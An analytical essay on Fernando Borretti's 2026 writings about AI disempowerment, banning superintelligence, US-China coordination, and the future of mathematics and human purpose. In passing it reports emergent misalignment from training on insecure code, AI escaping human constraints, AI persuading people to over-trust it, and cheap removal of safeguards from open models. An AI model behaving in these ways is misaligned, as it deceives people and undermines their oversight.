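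The effect Borretti blames on RL doesn't require RL either. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imitate 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes, without any rewards. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The special danger of RL is that the model finds the bad examples itself, by trial and error.

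### Handing over control willingly

Borretti also stopped assuming that people would want to stay in charge. He describes a weak version of disempowerment, which is his June argument about competition applied to people and companies as well as states, and a strong version, in which people give up power voluntarily. In the strong version, the AIs are so clever, pleasant and moral that people decide, correctly, that the AIs can do a better job. Alignment doesn't prevent this, since a better-behaved AI is easier to trust with power.

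He came to believe the strong version gradually, by watching how people use today's AI. Besides writing and programming with it, they consult ChatGPT before major decisions and treat it as an oracle. They settle online arguments by posting a screenshot of its answer, without caring whether the answer is correct. He asks what people will do in 2035 if they already defer this much to flawed systems.

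All this comes from Borretti's own observation, and taking advice is different from giving up power. Someone who consults a lawyer can still ignore the lawyer. They begin to lose control when they can no longer judge the advice or manage without it, so his example of programmers who stop learning to program is stronger than the one about screenshots. There is better evidence that AI can influence people. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reports on four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans on policy questions and donations to charity. This makes it more plausible that people would hand over power, but less certain that they'd be right to, because an AI can persuade people to trust it more than they should.

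### The argument that superintelligence is not inevitable

If alignment can't solve the problem, the remaining option is not to build superintelligence. Borretti argues in *On Inevitability*, dated 31 August, that this option exists, though many people think it doesn't. He accepts that Samuel Butler noticed in 1863 that machines were improving faster than people, that the brain evolved without foresight, and that something better seems physically possible. He also accepts that humans probably won't be the dominant intelligence a million years from now. But just as a person who will die someday need not die today, he argues, it doesn't follow that people should build a superintelligence now.

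Borretti suggests attaching a deadline to claims of inevitability, such as saying that AGI is "5-inevitable", meaning inevitable within five years, or that ASI is "10-inevitable". He thinks such claims are false because so few people can advance the technology. He counts two frontier companies, both in the same city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to make slight progress. Researchers move between companies and adopt the same methods at the same time. Only America and China are in the race. The spread of nuclear weapons once looked far harder to stop, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

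The count was nearly right at the end of 2026. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's best model first and OpenAI's second. Google also belongs near the front, and Borretti includes its London-based AI laboratory, DeepMind, among the places where the researchers work. The more serious difficulty is that others catch up. Also in November, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which was only some months behind the leaders and which anyone with enough hardware can run. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure covers the use of models, not their training, but it suggests how quickly a leading capability becomes common. A government could stop frontier development today by dealing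 with a handful of companies, but it would have to watch many more to keep it stopped for decades.

Borretti then takes up three arguments for going ahead. One is that ASI is too profitable to forgo. He replies that humans wouldn't receive the profits, and compares humanity's place in a world of vastly superhuman machines to that of an ant colony at Verdun, blown up by a stray shell. He adds that rich societies already give up valuable technologies out of caution, and quotes Scott Alexander's joke that we "designed our society for excellence at strangling innovation" and have finally met a problem that calls for it. Borretti's main example is nuclear power, which he calls effectively illegal everywhere. But China has been building reactors for years, which suggests that America could stifle AI while its main rival kept developing it.

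His reply to those who believe that history has destined humanity to build its successor is more convincing. Any trends that point to ASI also point to other futures, such as ones in which humans upload or enhance their minds. These futures exclude each other, so the trends can't show that any one of them is destined.

Borretti answers the argument that China will build ASI if America doesn't by saying that the Chinese can understand the danger too. He argues that, as humans, Americans and Chinese people have more in common with each other than with any ASI, and that neither country gains by destroying itself. He concludes that if ASI leads to ruin, people must stop it from being built.

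His conclusion doesn't quite match his reasons. He argues that people who are economically useless will be powerless, but AGI could make them useless without being superintelligent. In November he himself asked whether non-superintelligent AI might still automate almost all jobs. A ban on ASI alone could therefore fail to prevent the world he described in June.

### Regulation and China in late 2026

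Events after August gave Borretti some encouragement. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November 2026, Reason magazine objected in a headline that the bill "would criminalize today's AI". Any ban faces this difficulty because it has to cover some systems that fall short of superintelligence in order to stop development before anyone reaches it. The bill hadn't become law by early December, and Casar was calling a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

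Borretti also says that AI companies have little political power to oppose regulation. This follows from his view in June that companies can lobby the state but can't veto its decisions. They may not need a veto if they can help write the law. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which safety advocates called weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it after the criticism, so the companies' influence is limited but not negligible.

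People close to the Chinese leadership do understand the danger, as Borretti expected. The best evidence is an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But none of this is an offer to stop. Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, and that month the United States tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips.

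### Competition and cooperation

Borretti's trust in cooperation is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in June, when he expected states that keep humans in charge to lose to states that don't. If America and China can agree not to build ASI, they could presumably also agree not to let AI run their armies.

The best way to reconcile the two claims is to separate the decision to build ASI from the decisions that come after it. Once AI is everywhere, generals gain a small advantage from each extra decision they leave to it, and rivals can't easily see this happening. Building ASI, however, takes enormous data centres that rivals can see, and in Borretti's view the builder dies along with everyone else.

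Suppose a government values a world where neither side builds ASI at 3, sole possession of an ASI that it controls at 5, a rival's sole possession at 0, and an ASI that nobody controls at −100. If p is the chance that the builder keeps control, building alone is worth 5p − 100(1 − p), which is more than 3 only if p is above about 98%. So a government with anything like Borretti's fears should stop if it trusts its rival to stop. If it expects the rival to build ASI anyway, stopping doesn't remove the danger, and joining the race offers a chance of winning it. Agreement is possible, but it depends on inspection and on both governments doubting that they could control an ASI, because a government that believes its engineers have solved alignment will be tempted to cheat.

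In *On Vulgar Materialism*, Borretti uses the wars of 1914 and 2022 to show that the rich don't control the state. The same wars are another reason for caution, because they show that rulers don't reliably act on the rational self-interest he counts on in the case of China. He could answer that those rulers expected to survive, though the Tsar and his family were killed.

### Borretti's quarrel with AI safety

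Borretti thinks the belief in inevitability has corrupted AI safety in particular. Much of the field grew out of the rationalist community, a loose group of writers around the website LessWrong who try to reason carefully about distant risks. He says that many rationalists, perhaps most, believe both that ASI is coming whatever anyone does and that it will be wonderful if it "goes right". These beliefs support each other. The promised benefits are so great that nobody wants to stop, and if nobody can stop, it is rational to keep looking for a safe way to build ASI even when there may be none. His examples include the AI 2040 scenario, which ends with humans solving alignment and "passing the torch" to the AIs.

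Borretti also quotes Soares, who called aligned superintelligence "our best bet" for turning the universe's resources into flourishing. Soares is a poor example of someone who has given up on prevention, since he and Yudkowsky argued for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The quotation shows that he wants an aligned superintelligence eventually. He agrees with Borretti about what to do now, but they disagree about whether people should ever build one if they learned how to do it safely. Borretti's use of Alexander's joke also shows that rationalists have made the case for stopping.

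Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, rejects the benevolent machine ruler for different reasons. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, he argues that alignment means "robust reasonable compliance" with detailed rules that humans write. Where the rules are unclear, the AI should do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable, and appeal to higher values only to fill gaps. Barak accepts that such an AI would never prevent a nuclear war by disobeying orders, as people credit the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov with doing in 1983. He wants humans to decide when to change or break the rules.

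Barak's test answers Borretti's complaint about definitions, because an AI that seized power for humanity's good would plainly fail it. It is a weaker answer to Borretti's political fears. Barak leaves open who writes the rules, admits that someone could write rules demanding maximum harm, and says that technical means alone can't stop governments from using AI for surveillance. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to achieve robust compliance. Airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but they took 50 years to cut the death rate about a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have that long.

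The physicist Michael Nielsen is closer to Borretti. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the main danger is the power ASI gives its users, which exists even if ASI never rebels. His example is a doomsday cult that asks for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. An aligned ASI would refuse, but other people can build one without safeguards or remove the safeguards from an existing one. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Nielsen concludes that alignment is unstable, and that much alignment work brings dangerous capabilities closer by making AI more useful.

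Nielsen's argument gives Borretti a reason to prevent ASI that doesn't depend on the machines' goals or on people becoming unemployed. But it is also a problem for Borretti, who prefers a future in which human intelligence is enhanced. Nielsen thinks enhancement would probably increase the danger, since enhanced people could discover the same weapons.

### What can anyone know about superintelligence?

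*Futurism Is Always Extreme*, published five days before *On Inevitability*, explains why Borretti thinks careful forecasts sound wild. A forecaster starts with a description of the world and repeatedly applies a rule for how it changes. With a detailed numerical model, the forecaster can predict dates, but only for the near future. A rough model, such as "computers are improving faster than people", lets the forecaster predict that computers will overtake people, but not when. If the forecaster continues until nothing changes, Borretti says, the only possible outcomes are something like heaven, with uploaded minds and engineered galaxies, or a crash to zero.

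His point about dates explains the mistake he attacks in *On Inevitability*, where people infer "soon" from a model that doesn't specify dates. The claim about heaven and hell is weaker. Models can cycle forever or settle at a moderate level, as when a population grows until it runs out of food. His picture of humans living like mice in a factory is neither paradise nor extinction. A model that follows a rule automatically also leaves out the choice to stop, which he now wants people to make.

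By 12 November he was thinking in branches. In *Possible Futures*, Borretti asks six questions:

- Do we reach ASI, or does the intelligence explosion fizzle out and leave AI worse than humans at some things?
- Do we solve alignment, or does the AI have values of its own?
- If we solve it, is it intent alignment or value alignment?
- If the AI is unaligned, does it destroy us, or care enough to stay out of our way?
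- Is there one ASI, a small group of them, or a whole ecology?
- Without ASI, does lesser AI still automate almost all jobs?

Barak claims that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, and supports this by comparing it to North Korea. The number of superintelligences matters here, since one hostile state with nuclear weapons is survivable partly because other states have them too.

Borretti did not quantify his fears in the essays of that summer. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, he ranked the ways his forecast of disempowerment might fail, placing extinction by ASI third, just below lasting human advantages in some kinds of work and just above the aligned dystopia. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, he wrote that he states his predictions as certainties only for simplicity. He thought the best argument against expecting rapid progress was that RL might not generalise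 beyond fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, though he doubted this limit would last long.

He was more cautious still in *ASI as a Black Box* on 16 November. He argues that the definition of ASI tells us very little about what one would be like. Physics rules out travelling faster than light, but no comparable theory sets the limits of persuasion, so we need experiments to find out whether "superpersuasion" is possible. The experiments that Clark reported show that AI can beat human experts, but not how much further it could go. Borretti guesses that greater intelligence would speed up scientific discovery through better hypotheses and experiments, but nobody knows by how much, because discovery also depends on existing knowledge and access to observations.

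In August Borretti had written that people "will lose control" and that the machines would crush them, which is more than anyone can deduce from so little. A small chance of losing everything can still justify a ban. But because the outcome is uncertain, he has to show that the danger is large enough to outweigh the medicine and science people would give up, and that a ban would reduce that danger.

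## Mathematics, intellectual life and human purpose after automation

Even if the machines were safe and the state paid everyone generously, Borretti would still object that people had nothing left to do that anyone needed. He first developed this objection for mathematics, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, which he wrote at the start of August, the day after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved ten open problems.

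In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) discusses ten problems for which OpenAI published proofs. He writes that nobody had made progress on the main question of any of them for at least a decade. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each, and published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Willison noticed that OpenAI hadn't mentioned how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

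### The jobs mathematicians hope to keep

Borretti spends most of the essay listing the ways he expects mathematicians to console themselves and explaining why he thinks each will fail. Some will say that humans can still choose the problems. He expects AI to overtake them in taste and intuition too, after which anyone who tries to steer it will get worse results than someone who just gives it a proof checker and pays the bill. Others will hope to teach what AI discovers, or to decide which results matter and organise them into a theory. He thinks AI will do both better, and that no human audience will exist for lessons in frontier mathematics anyway. People could become the AI's students instead, but only until the frontier is so far from elementary mathematics that nobody can reach it in a lifetime, however narrowly they specialise.

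Borretti rejects the hope that somebody will have to understand the results before anyone can use them. He argues that AIs will turn the new mathematics into new science, and the science into new engineering. He expects firms that stop to explain it all to a human to lose to firms that don't, leaving people to live among marvellous devices that none of them understand.

This last reply is strong, because checking correctness was one of the main practical reasons for studying a proof, and Lean has removed that reason. The reply about students is weaker, because mathematicians keep finding shorter routes to old results. Undergraduates now learn in a year or two what took earlier mathematicians two centuries to work out, and Borretti himself expects AI to be a superb teacher.

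Borretti takes the comparison with chess more seriously. Computers have been far better than people at chess for decades and people still play it, so they might keep doing mathematics too. He answers that chess is self-contained. Hardly anyone wants to watch two engines play each other, so better engines don't put human players out of work. But mathematics helps people understand planets and drugs, so a machine that does it faster and more cheaply is worth a lot of money.

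That explains why firms would stop paying human mathematicians, but not why people would stop doing mathematics for pleasure, since a hobby doesn't have to be competitive. Another difference from chess is more troubling for the hobbyist. Two people playing chess create a new game whose result nobody knows, however strong the engines are. A research mathematician usually wants to discover something nobody has known before, and a machine can prevent that by finding it first.

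### What mathematicians thought

The mathematician Matt Baker agrees with much of Borretti's forecast but uses the chess comparison hopefully. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, written in September, he expected AI to become at least as creative as the best living mathematicians "pretty soon". He thought people would remain useful for a while as curators of mathematical knowledge, and would go on doing mathematics afterwards for the same reason they play chess. He also took comfort from Gödel's theorem, which he read to mean that there will always be problems even the best AI can't solve. But the theorem gives humans no advantage, because it doesn't imply that they can solve those problems.

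The two men differ more about what mathematics is for. Baker thinks its main purpose is to improve human understanding. A firm can do without that understanding, but someone who wants to understand a theorem can't have a machine do it for them. Baker therefore expects part of mathematics to become more like a liberal art, in which people digest and explain what AI has found. It's less clear who would pay for this work. He says most universities employ so many mathematicians because so many undergraduates take mathematics courses, and teaching is one of the jobs Borretti expects AI to take.

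In June, the mathematician Terence Tao had been hopeful, describing large collaborations in which people would keep the creative parts and leave the technical grunt work to AI. Baker quotes a later, more worried remark, in which Tao says that mathematicians pose problems mostly because the effort to solve them develops the field, so an AI that solves one too early, without showing how, can do more harm than good. Baker's colleague Josephine Yu feared that mathematics would become "machines talking to machines", and that graduate students would lose the time and space to struggle. So Borretti was not alone in his gloom. But he thinks people can still refuse the technology, while Baker thinks they can only adapt to it.

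### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, called it the most famous problem in mathematics. The communities that maintain Lean and its library of proofs verified the result. Since his student days, Alpöge had secretly planned to attack the problem decades later. He wrote that it was natural to feel this was an end, but that he believed it was the beginning of something far greater, and that Claude had left him in awe.

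Borretti was appalled by the announcement, which he says "reads like a suicide note" in *Re: Riemann*, published on 21 November. He contrasts it with the novelist Ayn Rand's account of the launch of Apollo 11, which thrilled her because people had planned and controlled its enormous power. He also describes a mural he loves, Diego Rivera's *Man, Controller of the Universe*, in which a worker surrounded by stars, cells and machinery has his hands on the controls. When Borretti reads Alpöge, or Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he finds Claude in the centre and people in the margins, waiting for gifts, which he calls "a betrayal and a surrender".

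Borretti's contrast holds even though people built Claude and an admirer of Apollo could be proud of that too. Rand's pride depended on human control, and nobody planned the steps of Claude's argument as engineers had planned the rocket. But Borretti passes over Alpöge's part in the work. Alpöge says he guided the pair to the right setting for the final argument before Claude outpaced him.

The proof is also mixed evidence on whether people will be able to follow AI mathematics. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes it as very long, complex and "alien-seeming". But Alpöge reports that one of the ideas behind it made a related result, once among mathematicians' proudest achievements, very simple. If AI often simplifies old mathematics while extending it, human students will be able to keep up for longer than Borretti thinks.

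### Why private study needs other people

Borretti once expected AI to take over his job without affecting his hobby. He would manage coding agents at work and go on designing languages and reading papers in his own time. *No Man Is an Island*, dated 9 October on his website, explains why he no longer thinks this works.

Borretti argues that sustained intellectual work needs two things that nobody can supply alone: existing work to build on, and motivation. He divides motivation into love of the thing itself and the wish to be useful to other people and earn their esteem. The love comes and goes like any emotion, which he thinks is good, since otherwise everyone would be stuck in lifelong unproductive obsessions. The wish to be useful keeps people going when the love fades. A community supplies both needs, because people who publish give others material to build on, and people who cite or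 use that work give its author a reason to continue. If AI makes these contributions unnecessary, he expects the cycle to stop, and most private work with it.

Borretti uses programming as his example. Someone who publishes the solution to an obscure technical problem now mostly supplies training data. The next person with the problem asks Claude, which solves it without naming whoever found the answer. A new library may end up in many programs whose owners never learn that its author exists. A new programming language matters little to people who no longer read code. Programmers can grow endless private gardens with AI's help, he says, but they have no reason to take anything to the bazaar. In September he had also complained of a decline in programmers' skill and conversation.

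Some people have told Borretti that the collapse would be healthy, because it would drive out those who only want citations and fame. He replies that wanting to contribute to the world isn't a vice, and that few people could manage without it.

Borretti's premise about shared knowledge is hardly controversial. Cardiff University's *The Myth of Intellectual Individualism* makes the same point with a physics paper that lists more than 5,000 authors. The evidence about motivation is mostly other people's feelings. Strickler (2026) delayed publishing *The breaking of the world* for more than a month because he saw little point in adding to the noise. In it, he quotes a commenter who had worked for 24 years on one of the problems OpenAI solved and felt as if an ex-girlfriend had died in a car crash. Battelle (2026), in *Is AI Inherently Anti-Social?*, remembers making early web pages for imagined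 visitors and finds using AI "profoundly isolating" by comparison. These accounts show that Borretti isn't alone, but people who feel this way are the most likely to write about it.

Better evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. R. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied it in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by 25% relative to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful, and to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to it. Experienced members cut back about as much as beginners. One would expect this if people were asking ChatGPT instead of each other, but it doesn't show that they lost interest in programming.

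Communities can also decline for reasons other than AI. The newsletter post *mathematical community and the needs of the soul* describes a mathematics forum where moderators were so keen to remove poor questions, and so attached to votes and badges, that people could hardly ask questions that had no definite answer.

Chess is a harder case for Borretti here than it was in August. Engines have made human discoveries about chess almost superfluous, yet players still study, form clubs and admire each other, so they evidently don't need to produce anything useful to keep a community going. His argument works better for activities in which people value one another mainly for what they produce. Hardly anyone would adopt a programming language just to honour its designer, so language designers have more to fear than chess players. Mathematicians are somewhere in between, because they admire an elegant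 proof even when the result is old.

### Drudgery and convenience

In *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, published on 20 August, Borretti had criticised the hope that machines would do the dull work and leave people the rest. The familiar example is *Star Trek*, where everyone is an artist, a scholar or a starship captain. He gives two objections. First, drudgery and meaningful work are in the same "complexity class", a computer science term for problems of comparable difficulty, so technology that can automate one can automate the other. Second, people's behaviour suggests they prefer convenience to human relationships.

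Borretti grants that 250 years of automation went very well. He attributes this to inventors mechanising one task at a time, and argues that any task for which a human can design a machine or procedure is drudgery by definition. This helps explain why the past may be a poor guide to the future. Engineers could once automate only what they understood well enough to specify, but nobody writes out the procedure by which an LLM finds a proof. The definition is too broad, however, because whether a task is drudgery depends partly on why someone is doing it. Chess did not become drudgery when engineers designed Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

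His claim about convenience has a similar weakness. Each programmer who asks Claude instead of a chatroom saves an hour, but everyone shares the loss of the chatroom, so they may all choose convenience and regret the result. Strickler says he would give up AI without hesitation to go back to how things were, but one person can't bring that about by using less AI.

Clara Collier has the opposite worry. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, she fears that relationships will fill the space that work leaves, as many people expect. She looks at societies in which people got their standing from whom they knew. The nobles at Versailles had every comfort and spent their days on gossip, intrigue and disputes over rank. Susan Ostrander, in a 1984 study of upper-class women in an American city, found that they raised funds for the opera and the hospital while keeping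 their social circle closed. Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s had warm, lifelong friendships, but they bullied boys who did too well at school, and they failed to organise when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood. Collier concludes that people whose dignity depends on belonging to a group start policing the group, whereas work lets them earn respect from strangers for what they do.

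None of her examples is a society without work. The West Enders had jobs, though not careers, and the society ladies all had husbands with jobs. People in both groups also needed each other for money, marriages or position, and AI might remove that need too. Still, they didn't drift apart when work stopped mattering to them, though Borretti would have predicted that they would.

Collier's material on employment gives Borretti more support. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss studied Americans after the COVID-19 lockdowns and found that they were mostly relieved to return to ordinary jobs. A bartender from Las Vegas, who didn't want "free money for no work", said that people want to feel useful. One of Ostrander's subjects admitted that the "illusion of being useful" satisfied her, which suggests that people can manage with less usefulness than Borretti thinks. But the illusion may be hard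 to keep up when everyone knows that a machine could do the job better.

### Would people just spend time together?

In *We Won't "Just Hang Out"*, published on 28 October, Borretti addresses the usual answer to what people will do all day, which is that they will spend time together. He says this requires that other people exist, that they want to see you, and that you want to see them.

The first condition is that people need ways to meet. As a teenager he had trouble installing Linux, asked for help in chatrooms and made friends there. Today he would ask Claude. He expects work and university to disappear as meeting places, and he wonders why anyone would still live in a city. The second condition fails because the alternatives to company keep getting better and cheaper. He admits that this is less about AI than about consumer technology, since many people already go to work and then watch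 TikTok, and he thinks they will just watch TikTok once there is no work. The third fails because people who have never struggled with anything will have no skills or accomplishments, and will be too dull to be worth meeting.

Existing friendships might last, but Borretti asks how the next generation would form any. Much longer lives would make this worse, because friends would drift away, die in accidents or withdraw into simulated worlds, and people couldn't make new friends to replace them.

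Collier's West Enders answer the first point fairly well. They spent their evenings with siblings, cousins, in-laws and childhood friends, whom they hadn't met through university or a profession. They also prized good talkers, though few had the education that Borretti thinks makes people interesting. For most of history, most people couldn't read, but they still enjoyed each other's company. The second condition is more worrying, because company in the West End and at Versailles didn't have to compete with entertainment made for each viewer. Relatives are no harder to find than before, but such entertainment may make them less willing to go out.

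### Enhancing humans instead

*The Other Road*, dated 10 September, presents Borretti's alternative. He calls himself a classical transhumanist, and wants technology to change him so that he can learn, think and do more, rather than have a machine do these things for him. He is surprised and demoralised that people seem to prefer building "a benevolent god to rule over us" to becoming like gods themselves.

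Borretti says the world they want is Iain Banks's Culture, which he describes as an endless holiday where people consume entertainment for a few centuries and then end their lives out of boredom. He compares its citizens to chimps in diapers. He objects that these citizens have given up choosing their own future and don't mind, not that they suffer.

Other readers see the same books differently. The blog SelfAwarePatterns calls the Culture probably the closest thing to outright paradise in science fiction, and notes that while most of its people pursue hobbies or pleasure, some choose to work. The hero of Banks's *The Player of Games* is famous for his skill at games, although the machines could beat him easily. Borretti could reply that the hero is restless in paradise, and that when he finally does something important, the machines have manipulated him into it.

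Someone who has spent forty years in a painful or tedious job might reasonably choose the holiday. They would lose little control over the world, because they never had much, and would gain health, safety and time. Borretti infers from what people watch after work that they want nothing more from life, but tired people watch television for many reasons, and Strauss's workers did want more. His better objection is that the choice may be permanent. Unlike one person who retires to a comfortable life, a generation that hands the world to machines also decides for its grandchildren. A benevolent ruler could meet this objection only by letting people take back control, even when it thought they were making a mistake.

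Enhanced humans may not escape the competition Borretti describes. In *On Inevitability* he wrote that a single human needs the entire biosphere to live, while computers need only electricity, and that smart, fast and cheap minds should win in the long run. A person with a better brain would still be expensive to keep alive and would probably still need sleep. The path of human enhancement therefore depends on stopping ASI, which he believes governments can do.

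Even then, enhanced people would compete with each other, and those who refused the changes could end up as powerless as the unemployed in his pyramid. Uploading would get rid of the body, but the economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that if companies could cheaply copy uploaded minds, they would make copies until wages fell close to the cost of running them. Uploads that gave up leisure, friendship or idle curiosity might then outcompete those that kept them, yet Borretti wants enhancement partly to go on learning for its own sake. To protect that kind of learning, governments would have to limit how people copied and edited minds, perhaps for as long as they kept the ban on ASI.
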